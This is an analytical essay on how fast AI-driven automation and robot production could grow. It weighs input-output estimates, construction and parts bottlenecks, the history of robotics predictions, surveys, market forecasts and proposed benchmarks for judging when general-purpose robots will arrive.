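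The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* considers production methods better suited to cheap labour and finds doubling times of four to eight months. Some are old methods, such as those of a 1947 steel mill, which needed more workers than a modern one but less machinery. That is an advantage when robots are cheap and machinery limits growth. A factory at the 90th percentile gets about 50% more output than an average one from the same inputs, and Binder thinks AI could close only about a third of that gap. The resulting gain would be far below the threefold gain that Davidson and Hadshar expect from better-run firms.

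Vasco Grilo, who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that these analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little information about how likely it is. This criticism is fair because, although the input-output tables are good evidence about what existing machines could produce, the calculation assumes that robots can already do the work.

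### Closure for a whole economy

NASA's 1980 team did not know how small a self-sufficient set of machines could be. The new forecasts avoid that question by assuming that the whole industrial system copies itself. Davidson and Hadshar think individual robots probably won't be able to replicate. Instead, a large group of factories would replicate together, each making parts for machines that make parts for other machines.

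This solves most of the old closure problem. The world's industries already make every kind of machine they use, so nobody has to design a compact factory that makes all its own parts, including ball bearings. The system still needs people to operate, repair and redesign the machines, but Binder's calculation assumes that robots and computers do all of this work. It also treats the United States as a closed economy, so it assumes that imported goods, including advanced chips, could be made at home by similar methods.

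However, an industrial system could manage without a general-purpose robot. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) describes a workforce made up mostly of robotic arms, self-driving excavators and cranes, and manipulators on mobile bases. These machines would work in places designed for them and would not have to do jobs like tidying an unfamiliar living room.

Binder also argues that a few jobs robots can't do would not matter much at first. If people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could do it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. At one doubling a year, that would take a little over four years, and Binder expects engineers to have automated the last tasks by then. The arithmetic is the same as for a lunar factory that imports 5% of its mass, with human labour in place of the imported parts.

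In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluator METR, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate how easily AI systems could do without people. Cotra proposes a strict test of closure, which is whether AI systems could keep their power stations and factories running and go on expanding if every person died. Lee replies that the remaining human tasks are scattered around the world. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of its work, that person has to be in Chile, and the same is true of work on telephone poles and in crawl spaces. He thinks an AI-run economy would need tens of millions of people, while Cotra finds it plausible that thousands would be enough.

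Lee also doubts that AI would know everything it needed. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, because so much of the knowledge is in the heads of people who look after particular machines. Cotra answers that companies will have good reason to train AI on those jobs, and that a sufficiently capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error. She thinks AI will more likely than not pass her test within ten years, while Lee's median estimate is 50 years.

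### Would advanced AI soon bring capable robots?

The forecasts assume that AI able to do people's intellectual work will also solve robotics. One argument is that such an AI could operate existing robots. Binder defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. An AI able to do every remote job, including animation and mechanical engineering, would need to understand space and predict how objects move. Binder thinks it could therefore control a robot too. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and amputees farm and weld with simple hooks that have no sense of touch.

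Teleoperation shows that existing robot bodies can do many jobs slowly when controlled well. But Binder's conclusion follows partly from his definition, because an AI that could not operate a robot would be unable to do some remote jobs. An AI can be good at intellectual work without being good at operating robots. AI systems have solved famous open problems in mathematics, but GPT-6 Astra, which scored highest on RoboDojo's simulated robot tasks, failed more than three-quarters of them.

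AI might also design better robots. Inference Magazine argues that this would be slower than improving AI software, because somebody has to build a new robot finger and use it to test it, while a program can test a new AI system entirely inside a computer. The magazine looks at projects funded by Britain's research agency ARIA to see what robot hardware still lacks. One group is making a material for artificial skin whose electrical conductivity changes with pressure. Another is stacking liquid droplets and electrodes in layers that contract like a muscle, and a third wants to replace gearboxes with magnets. One rubber-like artificial muscle works but still needs a very high voltage.

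AI could suggest new materials or a better arrangement of sensors in such a skin. But simulation is a poor substitute for seeing how the skin holds up after a month of hard use. If a design needed ten such tests, each based on the result of the last, testing alone would take ten months, however quickly AI analysed the results. Testing many versions at once would help, if there were enough laboratories and people to build them. The need for physical trials is therefore a good reason to expect better hands to take years after AGI arrives, but it does little to support a forecast of many decades.

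A reader of the article replied that AI would not need to do robotics research before using robots, because people learn to operate an unfamiliar robot in hours and an AI much more capable than people should be able to do the same. This answers the objection for moving boxes or loading machines, where existing hands are good enough, but not for work that depends on fine touch, because even a very capable AI can't feel through a finger that has no sensors.

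Until robots are good enough, AI could direct people. Lee agrees that AI could run a whole society through workers with cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them, though he hopes people would refuse. Such workers could build the laboratories and factories that robot research needs. This would make the lack of good robots less of an obstacle at first, but growth would still depend on the number of available people.

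Robots also have to last. Lee points out that a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week is not worth buying. In the discussion of *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Todd expected that after a large increase in production, robot repair shops would be as common as garages. A reader replied that a car driven 20 hours a day, as long as Todd's robots would work, would cover about a million miles in three years and need several new engines and transmissions. Binder's tenfold price increase gives a rough idea of how wear would affect growth, since replacing robots ten times as often would cost the economy less than making each one ten times as expensive. But robots would have to do the repairs themselves, because there would soon be too few human mechanics.

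### Factories, gearboxes and mines

Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI, asked how fast production of humanoid robots could grow if they suddenly became useful and demand surged. They assumed that people would still run the factories. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China if spending is unlimited, and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an existing American car plant takes six to ten months. If demand jumped at the end of 2027, they think factories could clearly make 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million.

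Todd had suggested that converted car factories might make a billion robots a year in less than five years. Reaching that figure from about 10,000 would require tenfold growth every year. The fastest case that Denain and Rivière found was American synthetic rubber production in the Second World War, which grew 4.65-fold a year. When a reader made a similar comparison with wartime aircraft, Todd accepted that his figure sounded like a lot.

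Construction delays slow growth without stopping it. In a simple version of Binder's model, work began τ years ago on the machines that are finished today, when the economy was smaller, so the growth rate is *g* = *a* × *e*^(−*g*τ), where *a* is the rate without delays. If *a* is 0.8, output doubles in about 10 months with no delay, 17 months with a one-year delay and 22 months with a two-year delay. This is a good argument against the view that slow construction rules out fast growth, but it is weaker for the first few years, before there are automated factories to multiply.

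Precision parts may be a tighter limit at first. A humanoid in Denain and Rivière's parts list needs six planetary gearboxes, and the world makes about 3 million of that type a year. If all of them went into humanoids, factories could build 500,000 a year, about 30 times as many as in 2025. More dexterous hands could triple the number of gearboxes each robot needs. But making gearboxes doesn't require the clean rooms or extreme precision of chip-making, and Denain and Rivière think production could rise 10- to 30-fold by 2030 if demand were high enough.

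A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggested that doubling production of the most advanced chips every year might be the main obstacle, because the industry is complex and its equipment takes a long time to make. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, so such an economy could afford to build extra chip capacity early. He said he had not studied the question in detail. His reply addresses the cost of chip factories but not whether more spending would get them built faster.

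Binder puts mining at about 1% of output, so more expensive ores would have little effect. Oil is the exception, because an economy that grew fourfold would use up most of what remains. With solar power and batteries at the costs expected for 2030, the maximum growth rate falls from 0.79 to 0.45, so the economy would double in about a year and a half. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* argues that engineers could shorten the doubling time by designing solar panels to last one year instead of 25, using far less material. The energy system could then double in weeks, but Binder admits that robots and chips might hold back the rest of the economy.

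Permits get the least convincing treatment. The calculations in the third part assume no regulatory delays. Binder argues that even if one state or country refused to allow automated factories, another would eventually accept them because they would make it much richer. That is plausible for factories, but a mine has to be where the ore is, and a rival's success does not make a local government approve one quickly.

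### Robots in robot factories

Denain and Rivière note that robotic arms already work in robot factories, as they do in car plants. The best figures for a humanoid factory come from Agility's RoboFab, which makes between 150 and 500 robots a year in 70,000 square feet. Agility's target is 10,000 a year with a staff of 500. That would be 20 robots a year for each employee, or about 100 hours of human work per robot if each employee works 2,000 hours a year. This estimate leaves out everyone who makes the motors, gearboxes and chips.

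Those figures do not measure how much of the work robots do, but replacing the remaining workers with robots would not greatly increase production yet. Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 40,000 construction workers and 40,000 to 120,000 factory staff. Countries that make cars could find that many people. The estimate assumes that factories come close to Agility's target, which is at least 20 times RoboFab's present output. It also leaves out the suppliers again. Todd, too, expects robot labour to make little difference at first, except by keeping factories open all night. It would matter more once factories could no longer hire enough people.

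## Forecasting when general-purpose robots will arrive

Calculations of how fast robots could multiply start from the day the robots can do the work. People have been predicting that day since at least 1960, usually too early. Some recent forecasts of unit sales of humanoid robots, however, have been too low.

### Predictions from 1960 to 2018

The AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". He was wrong about the date. Twenty years later, the United States had about 4,000 industrial robots, most of them replaying recorded motions. But Muehlhauser (2016), who read many old AI forecasts in their original context, found that Simon had been more careful than the quotation suggests. Simon was largely right about which jobs would be hard to automate, as he expected people to keep their greatest advantage in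 flexible work in rough surroundings, including some manual jobs, and in face-to-face services.

Marvin Minsky may never have made the famous prediction that *Life* magazine attributed to him in 1970, that within three to eight years a machine would be able to read Shakespeare and grease a car. He vehemently denied saying it, and the article contained obvious errors, such as calling Turing "Ronald". John McCarthy gave a much wider range in 1978, when he reportedly put domestic robots "anywhere from five to 500 years away".

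AI researchers as a group were also less confident than their reputation suggests. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years and 32% in 20 to 50 years. The other 42% said it would take more than 50 years, and they were right. Some later forecasts were also too early, including Moravec's prediction of universal robots by 2010.

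Brooks has kept the most systematic record. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about robots, driverless cars and spaceflight, and promised to score them every year until 2050. In most of them, he predicted that something would happen "no earlier than" a given year. The table combines Brooks's *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026) with his July update, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*.

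| Prediction | No earlier than | Brooks's assessment in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A robot carries a parcel from a van and puts it inside the front door | Laboratory demonstration 2025, in use 2028 | No plausible demonstration |
| A robot gives elderly people several kinds of physical help, such as washing and getting out of bed | 2028 | No solid demonstration of even one |
| A robot gets around almost any American home, including steps and clutter | Laboratory demonstration 2026, expensive product 2030, affordable product 2035 | No demonstration by July |
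| Dexterous robot hands are generally available | 2030 (and by 2040) | Very slow progress on jointed fingers, much better suction grippers |

Brooks says he was a little too optimistic overall. However, a "no earlier than" prediction is right whether the event happens a year after the predicted date, 50 years after it or never. His good record is strong evidence that more optimistic people were wrong, but it does little to show when general-purpose robots will arrive.

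The scoring also depends on definitions. Brooks predicted that no major American city would have driverless taxis with a free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. Waymo opened its service to everyone in San Francisco in 2024. Brooks replies that this is not what the industry promised, because remote staff advise cars that get stuck and gig workers close doors that passengers leave open. In December 2025 a power cut put out the city's traffic lights, and so many cars sent staff requests for confirmation that replies were delayed and stationary cars blocked junctions. He has a point about how much help the cars need, but most passengers would probably say that the service arrived eight years before his earliest date.

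### Promises and sales

Many of the dates company heads have given are still in the future. Brooks wrote in September 2025 that investors had told him everyone knew humanoids would take over most human jobs in two years, which would be 2027. He also mentions the head of a humanoid company who expected robots in 10% of American households, or about 13 million homes, by 2030. Tesla has already cut its 2025 production target for Optimus.

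Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said in May 2026 that there would be at least 100 million humanoids in five years, and perhaps a billion. EconoTimes' *Musk Sees 100 Million Humanoid Robots by 2031* (2026) compares this with an estimate of 36,000 sold in the first half of 2026, only 6,000 of them full-size humanoids with AI control. If companies sold 72,000 in all of 2026, sales would have to quadruple every year for the total to reach about 100 million by the end of 2031, with about 74 million sold that year. That growth rate would nearly match that of wartime synthetic rubber, the fastest Denain and Rivière found.

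Market analysts, by contrast, have sometimes underestimated shipments. In July 2024, Omdia's *Global humanoid robot shipments to exceed 10,000 units by 2027* (2024) forecast that 38,000 humanoid robots would ship in 2030. By Counterpoint's count, companies shipped that many in the first nine months of 2026. Global Times' *Morgan Stanley doubles China humanoid robot shipment forecast again* (2026) reports that the bank raised its 2026 shipment forecast for China from 14,000 to 28,000 and then to 50,000 within about six months.

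These surprises reflect demand for humanoids more than their abilities. According to Interact Analysis' *Humanoid robot production surges tenfold in 2025 but commercial deployments remain limited* (2026), real-world use grew by only 10% in 2025. Sales of robots for shows and laboratories can grow very fast without making it much more likely that a robot will be able to clean a kitchen.

### Current forecasts and their definitions

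Surveys give very different dates, partly because they ask about different things. A 2023 survey, covered in The Star's *Robots could soon be able to take care of these household tasks* (2023), asked AI experts about 17 household tasks. In autumn 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed people who had published at leading AI conferences. The forecasters in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* were mostly AI professionals with five years' experience or less. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the most recent survey, conducted in April and May 2026. Superforecasters have an unusually good record on earlier forecasting questions.

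| Who answered | What has to happen | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts (The Star) | Robots can do 39% of household tasks | 2033 |
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2047 |
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | For every occupation, machines could be built that do it better and more cheaply than people | 2116 |
| Mostly junior AI professionals (Epoch AI) | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply, seemingly including physical ones | 2030 |
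| AI experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals at nearly all non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 |
| Superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute) | The same | 2047 |

The two AI Impacts answers are 69 years apart, although a machine that could do every task could presumably do every occupation. Respondents may picture separate tasks when asked about tasks, and whole jobs, such as nursing, when asked about occupations. A household robot needs to do only most manual tasks well enough to be useful, rather than every task better than anyone, so neither date is a reliable forecast for one.

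The Forecasting Research Institute's question covers only the non-physical tasks in mainly non-physical occupations, so its dates can't be read as forecasts about robots. An AI could meet the standard without being able to handle objects, but it must be on sale and cost no more than five times as much as a person for the same work.

The 2050 date also assumes that such AI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore about 40%, and it would reach 50% only in the late 2050s, judging by the experts' 75% date of 2065. The experts' date for office work is also later than the AI Impacts date for all tasks, including physical ones. The two dates come from different groups, but this inconsistency is another reason not to put much trust in either.

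The same panel's median expert expected driverless cars to provide 20% of American rideshare trips by the end of 2030, up from 0.27% in late 2024 (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). The share would have to double about once a year, on roads where the service already works.

Brooks made a forecast more closely related to general-purpose robots, predicting in March 2025 that the dexterity of robots in real use would remain "pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". He allows that dexterity may still improve markedly, so judging the prediction requires a test. He also expects companies to keep calling robots with wheels, three arms or simple grippers "humanoid". If so, the number of robots called humanoids could rise sharply even if none of them matches the human body.

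Market forecasts differ widely. Interact Analysis expects the market to take off in 2032 and shipments to pass 700,000 in 2035, according to Controls, Drives & Automation's *Humanoid robot revenue to reach $15bn by 2035* (2026). Berg Insight forecasts 26 million shipments in 2040, I-Connect007 reports. At Berg Insight's stated growth rate of 63.7% a year, that implies about 2.2 million in 2035. Goldman Sachs expects companies to produce about 6.5 million by 2035, according to the Russian technology writer Darth Sahara's *Goldman Sachs утроил прогноз по выпуску гуманоидных роботов к 2030 году* (2026).

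### Extending a trend

One way to forecast is to measure how fast robots are improving and assume they will keep improving at that rate. Figure's robot failed 44% of its household trials in September 2026. To fail only once in 1,000 trials, it would have to halve its failure rate almost nine times. It would reach that level in 2035 if each halving took a year, or in early 2031 if each took six months.

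Nobody knows which rate is right, because Figure has published only one round of that test. Developers usually change the tasks, the robot and the scoring from one model to the next, so their results can't be used to measure a trend. The easy failures may also disappear first, leaving rare ones that take longer to fix. Even a robot that does three chores perfectly may be unable to do a fourth.

Extrapolating a trend can also underestimate progress. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict the longest software task that AI could complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a person. The median expert said 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours at the start of the survey. Before the survey closed, a new model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

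Extrapolating the number of robots is no better. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel, 2026) fits a growth curve through about 10,000 humanoids in 2025 and a billion in 2050, which requires average growth of 58% a year. But the billion comes from a Morgan Stanley projection, and the timing of growth between those years comes from the bank's scenario for the United States. If the 2050 figure were 100 million, average growth would be 45% a year, and a similar curve could fit just as well. The paper presents its curve as a conditional scenario and finds that the date when robots outnumber people depends strongly on such assumptions.

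### Comparing with earlier technologies

In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks estimates from earlier technologies that a new research idea takes 10 to 20 years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. By his estimate, software then typically takes 20 years or more to spread widely, hardware takes longer, and reshaping the economy takes more than 50 years of large-scale use. In 2026, almost 40 years after Dickmanns's driverless van, Waymo had a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, still a tiny share of the city's cars.

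Brooks also cites SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, whose total launches grew from 46 to 582 in eight years. He calls that rate, about 38% a year, very high for a complex technology. A billion humanoids by 2050 would require much faster growth for three times as long. Such growth would be exceptional but not impossible, since robots are cheaper than rockets and the world already has about 1.7 billion motor vehicles.

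The difficulty with any comparison is choosing when to start the clock. Suppose robots need 33 years to reach a limited public service, as self-driving cars did:

| Starting point | Year | Implied date for a limited service |
|---|---|---|
| Japan's WABOT-1 humanoid | early 1970s | mid-2000s |
| DARPA Robotics Challenge finals | 2015 | 2048 |
| π0.5 does chores in unfamiliar homes | 2025 | 2058 |

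The earliest of these dates is already wrong, and the method gives no basis for choosing among the others. When a reader suggested that technologies now spread faster, Brooks replied that people always make the mistake of thinking "this time is different". His examples support caution about hardware, but AI may soon do much of the research on robots. Cars did not help engineers design better cars, and no earlier technology shows how much time AI's help would save.

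### Adding a lag to a date for AI

Forecasters can also start with a date for AI that can do nearly all remote work and add the time robots would need to catch up. This lag depends on what is holding robots back. The example below assumes, purely for the arithmetic, that such AI arrives at the end of 2030.

If existing robot bodies are good enough, the new AI only has to control them. Developers would still need to make it fast and cheap enough, then test it around people. Two years is a reasonable guess for this work, since Physical Intelligence went from π0 to π0.7 in less than two years.

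**Data.** Text and video don't provide experience of contact, so the AI may lack it. A rough extrapolation from Ma and colleagues' results suggested that 90% success on new tasks would require nearly 200 million hours of data. A fleet of 10,000 robots could record that in about 2.7 years. Allowing a year to build the fleet and another to train and test the policy, the lag would be about five years. With Goldberg's full 1.2 billion hours, the lag would be more than 18 years.

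**Hardware and production.** Robots may need stronger, more durable hands with a good sense of touch. If engineers go through three generations of hands, and each takes 20 months to design, build and test, that would take five years. Building factories would take another two. If production then quadrupled every year, it would rise from 100,000 robots a year to 6.4 million in three more years, for a total of ten years.

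| What is missing | Lag | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 2 years | End of 2032 |
| Data | 5 years | End of 2035 |
| Hardware and production | 10 years | End of 2040 |

These dates describe different robots. The 2032 robot could do chores that people can already do by teleoperating a robot, such as folding towels. A general-purpose robot would also need to do jobs that take strength or a fine sense of touch, so the longest lag fits the full definition best. The 2040 date also requires millions of robots, so a single working machine could come years earlier.

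A forecaster can't add the same lag to every AI date, because some of the work on robots is already under way. If good robot hands were going to be ready in 2040 anyway, moving the AI date from 2030 to 2035 would cut the lag from ten years to five and leave the robot date unchanged. The delays may also overlap. If each began only when the previous one ended, they would total 17 years, and an AI date of 2030 would give a robot date of 2047.

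The lag could be zero or negative. AI agents that deal with customers or order taxis already face some of the same problems as robots, such as unpredictable surroundings and actions that don't have the expected effect. Solving those problems in software might solve much of robotics too. A robot also doesn't need expert legal skills to clean a kitchen, so useful household robots could arrive before AI masters every office job.

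The biggest uncertainty is the starting date. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a 25% chance that the AI arrives in 2039 or earlier and a 75% chance that it arrives in 2065 or earlier, again assuming that it arrives this century. Those dates are 26 years apart, while the three lags differ by only eight years.

### Results that should change the estimate

The thresholds below are judgements, because no theory gives exact ones, but making them clear makes it harder to explain away a result afterwards. Most are well beyond what robots can do now.

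| What to check | Late 2026 | Shorter lag | Longer lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success in unfamiliar homes | 56% on three chores, in Figure's own test | 95% on 20 chores chosen by outsiders, by the end of 2028 | Below 70% on the same test |
| Gain on new tasks from doubling the data | About 5 percentage points in one experiment | At least 10 points, repeatedly | Under 2 points, repeatedly |
| Remote help for home robots | NEO relies partly on operators | Under 1 minute per hour | Over 6 minutes per hour in 2029 |
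| Robot hands | The most capable often cost over $50,000 | Under $5,000, with touch, 50 newtons per fingertip and 2,000 working hours without repair | No such hand at any price by 2031 |
| Share of humanoids going to factories and warehouses | 18% | Over 50%, with most customers ordering again | Under 20% in 2029 |

The home test should use at least 30 homes that the developer has never entered. Twenty chores in each would give 600 trials, enough to measure a 95% success rate to within about two percentage points if the trials were independent. Testers should publish every failure and intervention. They should also repeat the test with each new model, which would provide the missing trend.

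Testers could also have a practised person teleoperate the robot through the same chores, which would help show whether the policy or the robot's body causes the failures.

Brooks's delivery prediction is easier to check. He predicted that no robot would be in use before 2028 that could get out of a van, reach an ordinary house, climb any steps and put a parcel inside the door. He marked the prediction correct in July 2026, 18 months before the deadline, and will have to change the mark if a company starts regular deliveries of this kind in 2027.
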